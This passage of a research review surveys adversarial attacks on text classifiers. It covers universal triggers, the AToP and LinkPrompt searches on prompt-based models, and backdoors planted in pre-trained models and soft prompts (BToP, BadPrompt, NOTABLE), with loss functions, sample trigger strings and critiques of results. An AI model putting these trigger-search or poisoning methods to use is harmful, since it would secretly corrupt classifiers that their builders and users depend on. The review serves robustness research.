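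Contradiction examples were hard to flip with single-word triggers. Wallace and colleagues suspect this is because models associate entailment with words shared by the premise and hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of entailed hypotheses in SNLI use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. A fixed trigger cannot add the right words for every premise, so it cannot reliably make a pair look like entailment. The contradictions that did flip on DA nearly always became neutral. With the trigger "joyously", 29% became neutral and 0.03% became entailment.

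Logic may also partly explain why contradictions resist triggers. A hypothesis that contradicts its premise still does so after another claim is added, whereas an entailed hypothesis can stop being entailed. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from the model correctly labeling the altered text. But when Song and colleagues reran the original search with five words, it found "mammals tall beings interact near", which lowered ESIM's accuracy on contradictions from 79.8% to 13.4%. "Mammals" and "beings" resemble the general terms that crowd workers used for true sentences.

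Two classifiers trained on SNLI can therefore fail on the same word because both learned the same habit from the crowd workers' writing, even if their designs share no flaw. Prompting cannot be the cause, since neither model uses a prompt. Two prompt-based classifiers fine-tuned on the same examples could fail in the same way, so a trigger that works on both would be weak evidence of a flaw in prompting itself. However, triggers do not always transfer between models trained on the same data, as the uneven SQuAD results show.

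Triggers may transfer even between models trained on different datasets. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write new hypotheses following SNLI's instructions. BERT classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on these datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. A classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's. Proebsting and Poliak did not test triggers, but a word that predicts a label in both datasets could plausibly mislead models trained on either.

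### Readable triggers

A simple filter could catch "zoning tapping fiennes". Song and colleagues calculated that its words appear 14 times on average in the film-review data, while the words of an ordinary review appear about 6,700 times. They therefore searched for triggers that look like normal English.

Their method searches over inputs to a text generator instead of swapping tokens directly. The generator turns a list of random numbers, the noise vector, into a short phrase. The program attaches the phrase to a batch of reviews, measures the classifier's loss, and uses the gradient to adjust the noise vector so that the next phrase raises the loss. Because large adjustments produce garbled text, the program keeps the vector within a fixed distance of its starting point. It repeats this from 256 starting points and picks the phrase with the best balance between low classifier accuracy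 and low GPT-2 loss, a measure of fluency.

The search found the trigger "combined energy efficiency" for negative reviews. The next table gives percentage test accuracy with three-word triggers. The random trigger is the most damaging of 256 random sequences.

| Examples attacked | No trigger | Random words | Original search | Readable search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 89.0 | 49.2 | 18.9 | 43.0 |
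| Negative reviews | 82.6 | 32.8 | 9.1 | 20.0 |
| Entailment | 89.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Neutral | 86.5 | 17.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Contradiction | 79.8 | 61.5 | 47.2 | 54.6 |

Making the triggers readable reduced the damage they did. On positive reviews, the readable three-word trigger lowered accuracy only about six points more than random words did. The eight-word trigger "the accident forced the empty windows shut down" did better, leaving accuracy at 27.0%, compared with 41.6% for random words. On entailment the comparison is uninformative because every method brings accuracy almost to zero. One readable trigger there was "he was jailed", and a caption that doesn't mention jail doesn't entail a hypothesis that begins with those words.

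Song and colleagues also asked paid raters to compare the triggers. The raters chose the readable one as more natural in 78% of judgements, and in 61% when they saw it attached to a review. When shown single texts, they called 44% of the readable attacks natural, compared with 23% of the original attacks and 83% of the unaltered texts.

These triggers transferred to some extent between models and between datasets. Triggers found on an LSTM cut the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers found on SST reviews cut the accuracy of an LSTM trained on IMDB, a separate collection of film reviews, by 29 and 18 points, respectively. Classifiers trained on different examples can therefore share a weakness, at least when both learned to judge film reviews. In later work on LinkPrompt, Xu and Wang looked for readable triggers that work on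 prompt-based classifiers.

Arockiaraj and colleagues kept the original token search and added two filters. One allows only sequences that match common part-of-speech patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun. The other penalises phrases with high perplexity, meaning those to which GPT-2 assigns low probability. On subsets of SST's development data, accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.04 on positive reviews and from 0.89 to 0.12 on negative ones.

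Arockiaraj and colleagues did not bar sentiment words, so their triggers, which include "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and "fearlessly captivating vulnerability", add an opinion to the review, and a human reader might hesitate over the label too. This may partly explain why their attack looks much stronger than that of Song and colleagues. Just putting "bad bad bad" in front of positive reviews lowered accuracy to 0.38. Random triggers chosen for their effect on the loss lowered it to 0.11 on positive reviews and 0.20 on negative ones.

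They also tried adversarial training. In each round, they searched for new triggers, attached them to training reviews with the correct labels, and trained the classifier further. After 100 rounds, which took about two hours, accuracy on attacked negative reviews had risen to 0.48, from 0.12 according to the abstract or 0.03 according to the results table. Accuracy without triggers rose slightly, from 0.82 to 0.84.

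The best classifier was trained only on reviews with triggers attached. Those also trained on the original reviews reached an accuracy of 0.33 under attack and lost some accuracy on reviews without triggers. Even the best classifier got more than half of the attacked reviews wrong. Since the triggers came first in both training and testing, it may partly have learned to discount a review's opening words. The experiment did not test triggers placed elsewhere.

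Arockiaraj and colleagues conclude that the original weakness came from the dataset and not the model. That is plausible given the SNLI results, but this experiment doesn't establish it, because extra training on attacks could also help a model whose weakness came from its architecture.

### What the attacker has to know

In all these classification attacks, the attacker knows the task and searches on a classifier built for it. The classifiers are not prompt-based, so their failures cannot show whether a template or a verbalizer makes a model easier or harder to mislead. Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) point out in *FlipJev* that a trigger found on a traditional fine-tuned classifier attacks only that classifier's task, whereas a single model that serves many tasks can be misled across them. A pre-trained model falls between these two cases, because people build separate classifiers for many tasks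 from the same weights.

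## Triggers found on the pre-trained model alone

Xu and colleagues built the AToP (Adversarial Triggers on Prompt-based Learning) attack to test whether text that misleads a pre-trained model also misleads the prompt-based classifiers derived from it. The attacker never sees the classifier, its task or its training examples.

### Searching with plain text

The search uses passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The program hides one word in each passage, inserts a candidate trigger near the gap and measures how well the pre-trained model predicts the hidden word. It looks for the trigger t that minimises the average of

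log F(x′, t)_y

over the passages, where x′ is a passage with a gap in it, y is the hidden word, and F(x′, t)_y is the probability that the model gives to y with the trigger in place.

Suppose a passage begins "The bridge opened in 1932", with "bridge" hidden, and the model gives "bridge" a probability of 60%. When a trigger is added so that the passage reads "The [MASK] opened in Videos Loading Replay 1932", the probability falls to 2%, and its natural logarithm falls from −0.5 to −3.9. A trigger that lowers the correct word's probability this much in most passages scores well, regardless of which wrong words become more likely.

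The program chooses tokens using the gradient estimate and beam search of Wallace and colleagues, starting from random tokens. It keeps five candidate sequences at each step and uses 512 passages per trigger, in batches of 16. The search takes little compute. Xu and Wang's LinkPrompt, which uses a very similar search, needed about half an hour for a three-token trigger and an hour for a five-token one on a single graphics processor.

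Xu and colleagues also tried to make the passages resemble prompts. Most templates put the gap at one end of the text, so the program hides a word in the first or last tenth of the passage. It places the trigger after an early gap or before a late one, with zero to four words in between. The search for all-purpose triggers mixes both layouts, while the search for position-specific triggers uses only one.

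Many of the triggers look like text from buttons and menus on web pages. Examples include the three-token triggers "Email Cancel Send" and "Details DMCA Share" and the five-token trigger "Code Copy Replay WATCHED Share".

### Results on six tasks

Xu and colleagues built the target classifiers from RoBERTa-large for six tasks. Two classify film reviews, from SST and IMDB, and one sorts AG news stories into four topics. The other three detect fake product reviews, fake news and hateful tweets. They trained the classifiers on 16 examples per class, or 64 for the harder tasks of detecting fake reviews and fake news.

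Each task had two null templates, which add only [MASK] to the text, and two manual templates, such as "It was [MASK]." for film reviews. The trigger always went between the text and the template.

The table gives results for five-token triggers. All figures are percentages averaged over the four templates, and the published spread follows each attack success rate. An attack counts as successful if any of three triggers changes a correct prediction.

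| Task | Accuracy without trigger | Random words | All-purpose triggers | Position-specific triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 17.7 ± 13.9 | 49.4 ± 39.6 | 36.0 ± 21.2 |
| Fake news | 76.8 | 12.8 ± 7.9 | 64.5 ± 30.8 | 61.8 ± 23.9 |
| Hateful tweets | 81.8 | 29.2 ± 16.9 | 44.3 ± 14.0 | 51.1 ± 17.4 |
| IMDB film reviews | 85.7 | 8.1 ± 5.4 | 50.2 ± 31.7 | 43.7 ± 7.4 |
| SST film reviews | 85.5 | 33.0 ± 21.0 | 57.8 ± 37.8 | 62.6 ± 21.6 |
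| AG news topics | 87.1 | 5.6 ± 4.5 | 24.1 ± 26.9 | 43.9 ± 38.3 |
| Average | 83.8 | 17.7 | 48.4 | 49.9 |

The searched triggers did better than random words on every task. The position-specific ones averaged 49.9%, which Xu and colleagues quote in their introduction. That is about 32 points above the random-trigger baseline, with leads ranging from 18 points on fake reviews to 49 on fake news. Three-token triggers were weaker, at 36.0% for the position-specific set and 29.3% for the all-purpose set, compared with 12.4% for three random words.

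On SST, a success rate of 62.6% leaves an accuracy of about 32%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. A single trigger would be unlikely to lower accuracy that far. Nothing in the objective favours one label word over another, so a trigger may push every input towards the same label. If it made the classifier predict "good" for every review, it would flip every negative review and no positive one, for a success rate of about 50% on balanced data. Adding a second trigger that always produced "bad" would raise the combined success rate to 100%. Trying three triggers should therefore help most when they push inputs towards different labels, but the search does not select for this. Xu and colleagues do not split the successes by label, so we can't tell from their averages how often this happened.

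The spreads are very large, and for all-purpose triggers on news topics the spread is bigger than the average. Much of the spread comes from the type of template, as the next table shows for the two five-token sets combined.

| Template | Fake reviews | Fake news | Hateful tweets | IMDB | SST | AG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 15.2 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 37.9 | 36.1 | 7.6 | 32.9 |
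| Null | 70.1 | 65.4 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 84.3 | 60.5 | 65.4 |

On average, the triggers succeeded twice as often against null templates as against manual ones. On fake reviews, they succeeded 15.2% of the time against manual templates, compared with 17.7% for random words across all four templates. On news topics, the triggers succeeded 7.6% of the time and random words 5.6%. Xu and colleagues do not give random-word results for each type of template, and random words probably also succeed less often against manual templates, so the searched triggers may still have had some advantage. But on these two tasks, the triggers were much less effective against manual templates than the headline average suggests.

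A plausible reason is that a null template gives the model no hint about what kind of word is missing, so the trigger is the strongest clue next to the gap. By contrast, the words "It was" and the full stop after the gap already suggest that the missing word is a description. The gap's position before or after the text mattered much less. The two positions differed by under three points on average, and neither was consistently safer.

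The attacker still has to know the gap's position to choose between the two position-specific sets. This knowledge added almost seven points with three-token triggers but helped little with five tokens, where the all-purpose set did better on three of the six tasks. The tests of all-purpose triggers also relied on it to some extent, because they placed the trigger at whichever end of the text was next to the gap. An attacker who didn't know the template would have to guess the end or put a trigger at both ends, which Xu and colleagues did not try.

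### The same triggers on BERT

To test whether the triggers transfer between models, Xu and colleagues built prompt-based classifiers from BERT-large and attacked them with the triggers they had found on RoBERTa-large. The attack success rates below are averages over the six tasks.

| Trigger set | On RoBERTa-large (source) | On BERT-large (target) |
|---|---|---|
| All-purpose, 3 tokens | 29.3 | 29.8 |
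| Position-specific, 3 tokens | 36.0 | 38.7 |
| All-purpose, 5 tokens | 48.4 | 33.3 |
| Position-specific, 5 tokens | 49.9 | 41.3 |

Xu and colleagues call this strong transferability. The three-token triggers did slightly better on BERT than on RoBERTa, which is surprising because the search had fitted them to RoBERTa. On SST, the success rate of the position-specific three-token set rose from 33.4% on RoBERTa to 57.3% on BERT.

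Either the triggers exploit something that both models share, or BERT is easier to disturb with any stray words. A random-trigger baseline on BERT would help separate these explanations, but the published transfer results don't include one. If random words succeeded 18% of the time on BERT, as they did on RoBERTa, the best set would beat them by about 23 points. If they succeeded 35% of the time, random words would account for most of the apparent transfer.

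Xu and colleagues think the triggers work because scraps of web pages were left in RoBERTa's training text. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, so if the triggers do transfer to it, those scraps are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Is conventional fine-tuning immune?

The abstract of the 2022 paper claims that conventionally fine-tuned models "are not vulnerable" to triggers constructed from the pre-trained model. The body is more careful and says only that the researchers had so far failed to construct triggers that work better.

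They needed a different search, because a conventional classifier bases its prediction on the output vector of the marker token at the start of the text, not on a gap. The adapted search looks for the trigger that moves this vector as far as possible in the pre-trained model. In symbols, it maximises the sum over all texts x of

‖F(x, ∅) − F(x, t)‖

where F now stands for the marker's output vector and ∅ means no trigger. Xu and colleagues also tried lowering the probability that the model recognises the marker token as itself, but they report results only for the distance version. These are the results for five-token triggers, again in percentages.

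| Conventional classifiers | Fake reviews | Fake news | Hateful tweets | IMDB | SST | AG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without trigger | 85.5 | 86.2 | 81.5 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 86.1 | 82.9 |
| Success of random words | 11.0 | 2.6 | 6.4 | 8.1 | 10.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Success of adapted search | 14.6 | 2.9 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 12.0 | 5.8 | 9.3 |

The adapted search beat random words by about two points. With three tokens it did slightly worse than random words, at 4.0% against 4.8%.

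These numbers show that one search failed. The search favors triggers that move a vector far, but a vector can move far without crossing the boundary between two classes, and in a conventional classifier that boundary doesn't exist before fine-tuning. In a prompt-based classifier, the boundary depends largely on the output embeddings of words such as "good" and "bad", which are already in the pre-trained model. An attacker who has only the pre-trained model therefore knows less about the boundary of a conventional classifier. This gives conventional fine-tuning an advantage but doesn't make it immune. Someone with access to the finished classifier can search for triggers on it directly, and the triggers that Song and colleagues found on an LSTM also misled a conventional BERT-based classifier.

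Xu and colleagues also do not report the most direct comparison, which would be to insert AToP's own triggers into the inputs of the conventional classifiers. "Videos Loading Replay" might do no more harm there than random words, or it might do much more harm than the triggers from the adapted search.

The random words give better evidence of a difference, because their effect doesn't depend on the quality of any search. They changed 17.7% of correct predictions in prompt-based classifiers and 7.0% in conventional ones. The gap was largest on hateful tweets (29.2% against 6.4%) and SST (33.0% against 10.8%), and there was no gap on IMDB.

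This comparison is fair only if both kinds of classifier had the same training data, and the paper doesn't state how many examples the conventional ones received. Without triggers, the conventional classifiers' accuracy was about six points lower on IMDB and seven points lower on SST, as one would expect if both kinds had learned from 16 examples per class. But it was more than nine points higher on fake news, which is odd for a method that usually does worse when labels are scarce. Extra training examples made prompt-based classifiers harder to attack with AToP, so unequal data could account for part of the difference in vulnerability.

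### Other attacks on prompt-based classifiers

If prompt-based classifiers are generally fragile, they should also do badly against attacks that don't use triggers. Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested this on Adversarial GLUE, a version of the standard GLUE language tasks with examples that people or programs altered to mislead models. People checked that the right answers stayed the same. The altered examples existed before the experiment, and none is a universal trigger.

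Nookala and colleagues tested ALBERT-xxlarge, a masked language model with 235 million parameters, on six tasks. They trained classifiers in five ways, including LM-BFF, PET and iPET. LM-BFF is Gao and colleagues' prompt-based method, used here with solved examples added to each input. PET trains separate models on four templates and combines their predictions. iPET is a variant of PET that adds rounds of training in which earlier models label extra text for later ones. The relative drop is the share of its ordinary accuracy that a classifier loses on the altered examples.

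| Training | Labelled examples | Ordinary accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | full training set | 91.7 | 59.3 | 35.3 |
| Conventional | 64 per class | 66.2 | 50.9 | 23.1 |
| LM-BFF | 64 per class | 81.4 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| PET | 64 per class | 78.6 | 57.2 | 27.2 |
| iPET | 64 per class in each of two sets | 80.8 | 58.1 | 28.1 |

Nookala and colleagues conclude that LM-BFF is less robust than conventional fine-tuning, even when both use the same small number of examples. That conclusion depends heavily on how robustness is measured. With 64 examples per class, adversarial accuracy was almost the same, at 51.3% for LM-BFF and 50.9% for conventional fine-tuning. The conventional classifiers had a smaller relative drop mainly because their accuracy on ordinary examples was much lower. On RTE, a two-class inference task, they scored only 56.9%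 on ordinary examples, so they had little accuracy to lose before reaching chance.

The relative drops are also close in the comparison with full training (36.9% and 35.3%), and the fully trained classifiers had seen far more data. Nookala and colleagues report that LM-BFF had the larger drop on four of the six tasks, but their own accuracy results show this on three (SST-2, RTE and the paraphrase task QQP).

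PET's result is more useful to someone building a classifier, because PET used no extra labels and its adversarial accuracy was still six points higher than LM-BFF's. An alteration may mislead the model under one template but not another, so combining several templates probably removes some errors.

LM-BFF's adversarial accuracy fell slightly when the number of training examples per class rose from 16 to 64, then increased at 256. On SST-2 it was 56.5% with 16 examples, 54.1% with 64 and 63.1% with 256. On MNLI, a three-class inference task, it was 49.1%, 47.1% and 53.6%. The relative drop in accuracy was largest on both tasks with 64 examples, the number Nookala and colleagues chose for their main comparison. They describe a trend in which more examples narrow the gap, but this holds for only one of the two tasks, since the drop on MNLI was larger with 256 examples (36%) than with 16 (29%).

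The results for model size are similarly split. As ALBERT grew from 12 million to 235 million parameters, adversarial accuracy on SST-2 rose from 34.2% to 54.1%, and the relative drop shrank from 60% to 42%. On MNLI, adversarial accuracy rose from 32.9% to 47.1%, but the relative drop stayed between about 35% and 42%. Part of the larger models' improvement on altered text came from their higher accuracy overall.

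The choice of pre-trained model mattered at least as much. With LM-BFF on SST-2, RoBERTa-large was 58.8% accurate on the altered examples and BERT-large only 29.9%, although their accuracy on the unaltered examples differed by less than four points. This supports the suspicion that AToP's triggers carried over to BERT partly because BERT is easy to disturb.

Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023), in *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, found that prompting made classifiers more robust. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on full training sets, conventionally and with prompts, and ran four attacks that alter one input at a time by replacing words with near-synonyms or misspelling them. On yes-or-no questions, the synonym attack TextFooler lowered accuracy to 28.2% for conventional classifiers and 42.9% for prompt-based ones. Across three tasks and all four attacks, the prompt-based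 classifiers were about eight percentage points more accurate, with similar accuracy on unaltered text. They were also more robust when trained on small fractions of the data, so plentiful training data can't fully explain the difference.

Raman and colleagues traced the difference in robustness to the new output layer. Adding untrained weights made the prompt-based classifier much less robust, and removing some from the conventional classifier made it more robust. Label words with no connection to the task, such as "jack" and "jill", worked about as well as sensible ones. Without pre-training, the two methods were about equally robust.

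So the new layer seems to protect a classifier in one study and weaken it in the other. Both findings can be right if the layer's effect depends on what the attacker can access. An attacker limited to the pre-trained model can't see the new layer and so can't target it, whereas one who tests changes on the finished classifier can exploit a layer trained from scratch. The template may also matter, because Raman and colleagues found that averaging the scores from several templates, much as PET does, made the model harder to fool. They did not test universal triggers, though, so their results do not contradict AToP's.

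### LinkPrompt

AToP's triggers are easy to notice. In LinkPrompt, Xu and Wang changed the search to favour tokens that plausibly follow one another. Their total loss has two parts:

L(t) = L_adv(t) + α · L_sem(t)

The first part, L_adv, is the negative of the average cross-entropy on the hidden words. Cross-entropy for a single hidden word is minus the logarithm of its probability, so minimising L_adv makes the right words less likely, exactly as in AToP. The second part rewards fluency:

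L_sem(t) = −(1 / (L − 1)) · Σ F(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

Here L is the number of tokens in the trigger, and F is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The sum runs from the second token to the last because the first has no token before it in the trigger. The weight α sets how much fluency matters, and α = 0 gives AToP.

Suppose trigger P lowers the average log-probability of the hidden words to −4.0, but its tokens fit together poorly, with an average probability of 0.05. Trigger Q lowers the log-probability only to −3.8, but its tokens have an average probability of 0.45. At α = 0.1 the totals are −4.005 for P and −3.845 for Q, so the search selects P. At α = 1 they are −4.05 and −4.25, so it selects Q. Since the fluency term can only vary between −1 and 0, even at α = 1 it can't offset a loss of more than one unit in the attack term.

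The resulting triggers include "Loading Results View", "Related Articles Sega Console Controller" and "Drink psychologists Researchers Say Mandatory Testing Is". They resemble menus and headlines more than sentences, and they are still unrelated to the input, since a universal trigger can't fit every text. Xu and Wang had ChatGPT compare 300 texts per dataset with LinkPrompt triggers against the same texts with AToP triggers. It judged LinkPrompt's version more natural in 52% to 93% of cases, depending on the dataset and the trigger length. The AToP version always came first in the question, so a preference for the second option could have inflated these figures. Xu and Wang also acknowledge that their triggers fell short on naturalness in human evaluation.

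The attack tests used RoBERTa-large, the same six tasks and the same numbers of training examples as AToP. With five-token triggers, LinkPrompt's success rate exceeded 70% on every dataset at the best α, and came close to 100% on AG, SST and IMDB. On each dataset, LinkPrompt beat AToP with at least one value of α.

However, the best α differs between datasets, and Xu and Wang identified it from the attack results, which an attacker who has never seen the downstream classifier wouldn't have. Choosing the best α afterwards also makes it likely to beat AToP by luck. If α had no effect and each test compared five values of α with AToP, the best of the five would beat AToP five times out of six. On six independent datasets, it would beat AToP every time with probability (5/6)⁶, or about a third. The real datasets aren't independent, since the same triggers attack all of them, and this probably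 makes beating AToP on all six even more likely.

The transfer results on BERT-large allow a fairer comparison, because Xu and Wang published the success rate for each α. The table averages these rates over the six datasets. The third column shows how much the average varies with α when all datasets share the same value, and the last column shows the average with the best α for each dataset.

| Trigger length | AToP (α = 0) | LinkPrompt, same α for all datasets | LinkPrompt, best α per dataset |
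|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tokens | 60.8 | 38.4 to 43.9 | 48.0 |
| 5 tokens | 44.9 | 47.6 to 50.0 | 56.7 |
| 7 tokens | 49.1 | 51.8 to 58.4 | 63.1 |

With five or seven tokens, LinkPrompt beat AToP by an average of three to nine points at every α. Choosing α separately for each dataset makes the lead look much larger, at 12 to 14 points. With three tokens, AToP was far ahead, and LinkPrompt did not beat it at any α except on AG. These results also lack a random-trigger baseline.

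AToP's results in this table are hard to explain. Its three-token triggers did better than its longer ones, and their 60.8% is well above the 38.7% that Xu and colleagues reported as their highest three-token average on BERT. The two studies used different templates, as the ones Xu and Wang list all place the gap after the text. They may also have combined triggers differently when scoring, and luck in the search may matter too. When results for the same method vary this much, a difference of a few points between two methods means little.

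### Llama 2 and GPT-3.5

Xu and Wang also tried their triggers on two generative models. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they wrote an instruction to replace "[mask]" with one of the label words and added solved examples. They fine-tuned the model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. An answer counted as correct if the right label appeared among the first five tokens of the output, so a trigger could succeed by making the model write something irrelevant, without making it choose the wrong label. Triggers picked at random from those they had found did much better than random tokens. They also worked almost as well with manual templates as with null ones, unlike on RoBERTa and BERT.

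GPT-3.5-turbo was available only through its interface, so Xu and Wang used the same instructions without fine-tuning. They report these percentages for five-token triggers with α = 0.05:

| | AG | SST | Hateful tweets | IMDB | Fake news | Fake reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without trigger | 68.10 | 92.48 | 68.60 | 86.80 | 54.87 | 58.03 |
| Attack success rate | 62.05 | 23.82 | 39.94 | 51.04 | 64.23 | 39.85 |

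The highest success rate, on fake news, is the least informative because the model's accuracy there was 54.87% on a two-class task, little better than guessing. A classifier that guesses will change about half of its correct answers on a second try, even without a trigger. On SST, where the model clearly could do the task, the triggers changed fewer than a quarter of its correct answers. Any five stray words might have caused some of those changes, but there is no random-trigger baseline to measure how many.

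Xu and Wang suspect that the triggers affect how language models of many designs understand a sentence. The Llama 2 result gives this some support, but the GPT-3.5 result gives very little. *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* found that triggers transferred much less consistently in its wider tests of chat models.

### Searched and soft prompts remain untested

Neither study attacks soft prompts or prompts found by AutoPrompt. Xu and Wang mention AutoPrompt as background, but their target classifiers, like those in the AToP experiments, use null and manual templates. It is unclear whether the results would carry over to either kind of prompt.

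AutoPrompt may have a similar weakness, because AToP relies on fine-tuning changing the pre-trained model very little, and AutoPrompt doesn't change the model's weights at all. But Xu and colleagues point out that manual prompts are the closest to what a model sees in pre-training. Their search imitates pre-training by hiding words in ordinary sentences, so the same trigger might lose its effect when the gap follows less familiar text such as "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally".

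The results for null templates suggest that the words around the gap can protect a prediction from a trigger. In a searched prompt, a program chooses these words to make the right label more likely, so they might protect the prediction better than "It was" does. But the program chooses them using text without triggers, so they could equally well stop working once an attacker adds five tokens beside them.

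## Backdoors planted in pre-trained models and prompts

AToP looks for weaknesses in a model that its makers released in good faith. In a backdoor attack, the attacker supplies the model or trains the prompt, and teaches the model to respond to a chosen trigger. The attacker doesn't need to find a trigger that already works, but has fewer opportunities, because the victim has to download the attacker's files or pay the attacker to train a classifier. Backdoors are also a direct test of whether fine-tuning removes unwanted behaviour, because the experimenter knows exactly what the model had learned beforehand.

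### Six tokens and six vectors

Xu and colleagues also planted backdoors in RoBERTa-large in the 2022 paper that introduced AToP, using a method they call BToP (Backdoor Triggers on Prompt-based Learning). The attacker continues the model's pre-training on plain sentences from Wikitext and then publishes the altered model. Because the attacker doesn't know what tasks others will fine-tune the model for, BToP links each of six rare tokens, such as "cf", to a fixed output vector at [MASK] rather than to a label.

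To do this, it adds a backdoor loss L_B to the ordinary pre-training loss L_P:

L = L_P + L_B

L_B is the average, over all triggers tᵢ and passages x′, of

‖F(x′, tᵢ) − vᵢ‖

where F(x′, tᵢ) is the output vector at the gap when the passage contains the trigger, and vᵢ is the target vector for that trigger. The loss falls as the output approaches the target, whatever else the passage contains. Meanwhile, L_P keeps the model good at predicting hidden words when no trigger is present.

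Like AToP, the method assumes that prompt-based fine-tuning changes the model very little. If so, the finished classifier will still output nearly the same vector when the input contains "cf", and its verbalizer will turn that vector into some label. The attacker can find out which label by trying the trigger.

Each target vector repeats a pattern of four numbers 256 times to fill RoBERTa-large's 1,024 entries. Every pattern has two 1s and two −1s, which allows six arrangements. Dot products show how they relate:

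(−1, −1, 1, 1) · (−1, 1, −1, 1) = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0

(−1, 1, −1, 1) · (1, 1, −1, −1) = −1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 0

(−1, −1, 1, 1) · (1, 1, −1, −1) = −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4

Two vectors with a product of 0 are orthogonal, or at right angles, and two with a product of −4 point in opposite directions. Repeating the patterns multiplies these products by 256 but leaves the angles unchanged. The six targets therefore form three opposite pairs, and targets from different pairs are orthogonal.

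Opposite targets help because the model scores a word by the dot product of its output embedding with the vector at the gap. Negating the vector negates each score, apart from any constant the model adds for that word. Suppose output embeddings have only four entries, and are (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for "good" and (0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2) for "bad".

| Vector at the gap | Score for "good" | Score for "bad" | Prediction |
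|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.0 | bad |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0.2 | 0.0 | good |
| (−1, 1, −1, 1) | 0.6 | −0.2 | good |

In a two-class task, a pair of opposite vectors will usually give the attacker one trigger for each label. If each label were equally likely, six unrelated vectors would all produce the same label with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. The orthogonal pairs are useful when one pair barely separates the label words or when there are more than two labels, but they don't guarantee that the triggers will produce every label in a larger task.

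Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the altered model on the six tasks they had used for AToP, with the same null and manual templates. All figures are percentages averaged over four templates.

| Task | Accuracy, clean model | Accuracy, backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 85.9 | 83.8 | 99.7 |
| Fake news | 76.8 | 75.2 | 99.8 |
| Hateful tweets | 81.8 | 79.3 | 99.6 |
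| IMDB film reviews | 85.7 | 84.4 | 98.1 |
| SST film reviews | 85.5 | 88.9 | 99.9 |
| AG news topics | 87.1 | 86.0 | 100 |

Clean accuracy fell by about one point on average, too little for a builder to notice without a clean model for comparison. The template gave no protection either. On fake reviews, manual templates had limited AToP's five-token triggers to a 15.2% success rate, but BToP averaged 99.7%, so no template can have held it below 98%.

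As with AToP, an attack counts as successful if any trigger in the set changes the prediction. On AG news, two triggers that produce two different topics are enough for a 100% success rate, because at least one of those topics must be wrong for any story. The result therefore doesn't show that an attacker could choose freely among all four topics.

Attack success also stayed high when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on 128 examples per class, whereas AToP's triggers became less effective as the number of examples grew.

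### Poisoning the training of a soft prompt

In BToP, the attacker alters the pre-trained model, whereas *BadPrompt* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who starts from a clean one. A customer uploads a few labelled examples and pays the attacker's service to train a classifier with a soft prompt. The classifier works normally but gives a label of the attacker's choice when a trigger appears. Cai and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large with P-tuning and DART, two ways of learning soft prompts, using 16 training examples per class.

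Such small training sets make it hard to hide a backdoor. Cai and colleagues applied four existing backdoor methods to DART. The two with the highest success rates, LWS and EP, left clean accuracy at around 50% on the two-class tasks, which is no better than guessing, so any customer who tested the classifier would have rejected it.

BadPrompt avoids this by choosing triggers that suit the task. It takes short combinations of words from training texts that have the target label and keeps those that a clean classifier most confidently assigns to that label. It then drops any candidate whose output vector resembles those of texts with other labels, because training on it could harm clean accuracy. It learns which of the remaining candidates to use for each input. Picking a single candidate has no useful gradient, so during training BadPrompt uses a weighted blend of the candidates' embeddings.

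Across five datasets, the success rate ranged from 89.4% to 97.3% on DART and from 90.4% to 99.2% on P-tuning, with clean accuracy between 85% and 92%. On MR, another set of film reviews, success on DART was 97.1% when the trigger was adapted to each input and 72.0% when every input received the top-ranked candidate. Cai and colleagues report that poisoning two of 32 examples was enough for success rates above 97% on three of the datasets.

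Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. The candidates are phrases that a clean classifier already associates with the target label, so adding one to a text could change the prediction without any poisoning. Testing the same triggers on a clean classifier would show how often that happens. The attack trains the model's weights together with the soft prompt, so it doesn't show that a soft prompt could carry a backdoor by itself.

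PoisonPrompt comes closer to that case. According to *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), the attacker poisons some of the training data during prompt tuning so that the prompt module itself learns the response to the trigger. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025) describes a similar attack on text summarisation and generation that poisons prefix-tuning, which learns vectors placed before the input.

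### One backdoor for three kinds of prompt

BToP's classifiers used manual templates or no template, and BadPrompt's used soft prompts. *NOTABLE* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2023) planted a backdoor in a pre-trained model and tested it with manual, searched and soft prompts. Its results are the most direct evidence on whether different kinds of prompt inherit the same weakness.

Mei and colleagues aimed the attack at the encoder, the stack of layers above the embedding table. They noticed that rewording or moving a prompt hardly affects accuracy, and inferred that the encoder can link a decisive word in the input directly to the word it predicts, with little help from the template. A trigger that uses such a link should still work with a new template or task.

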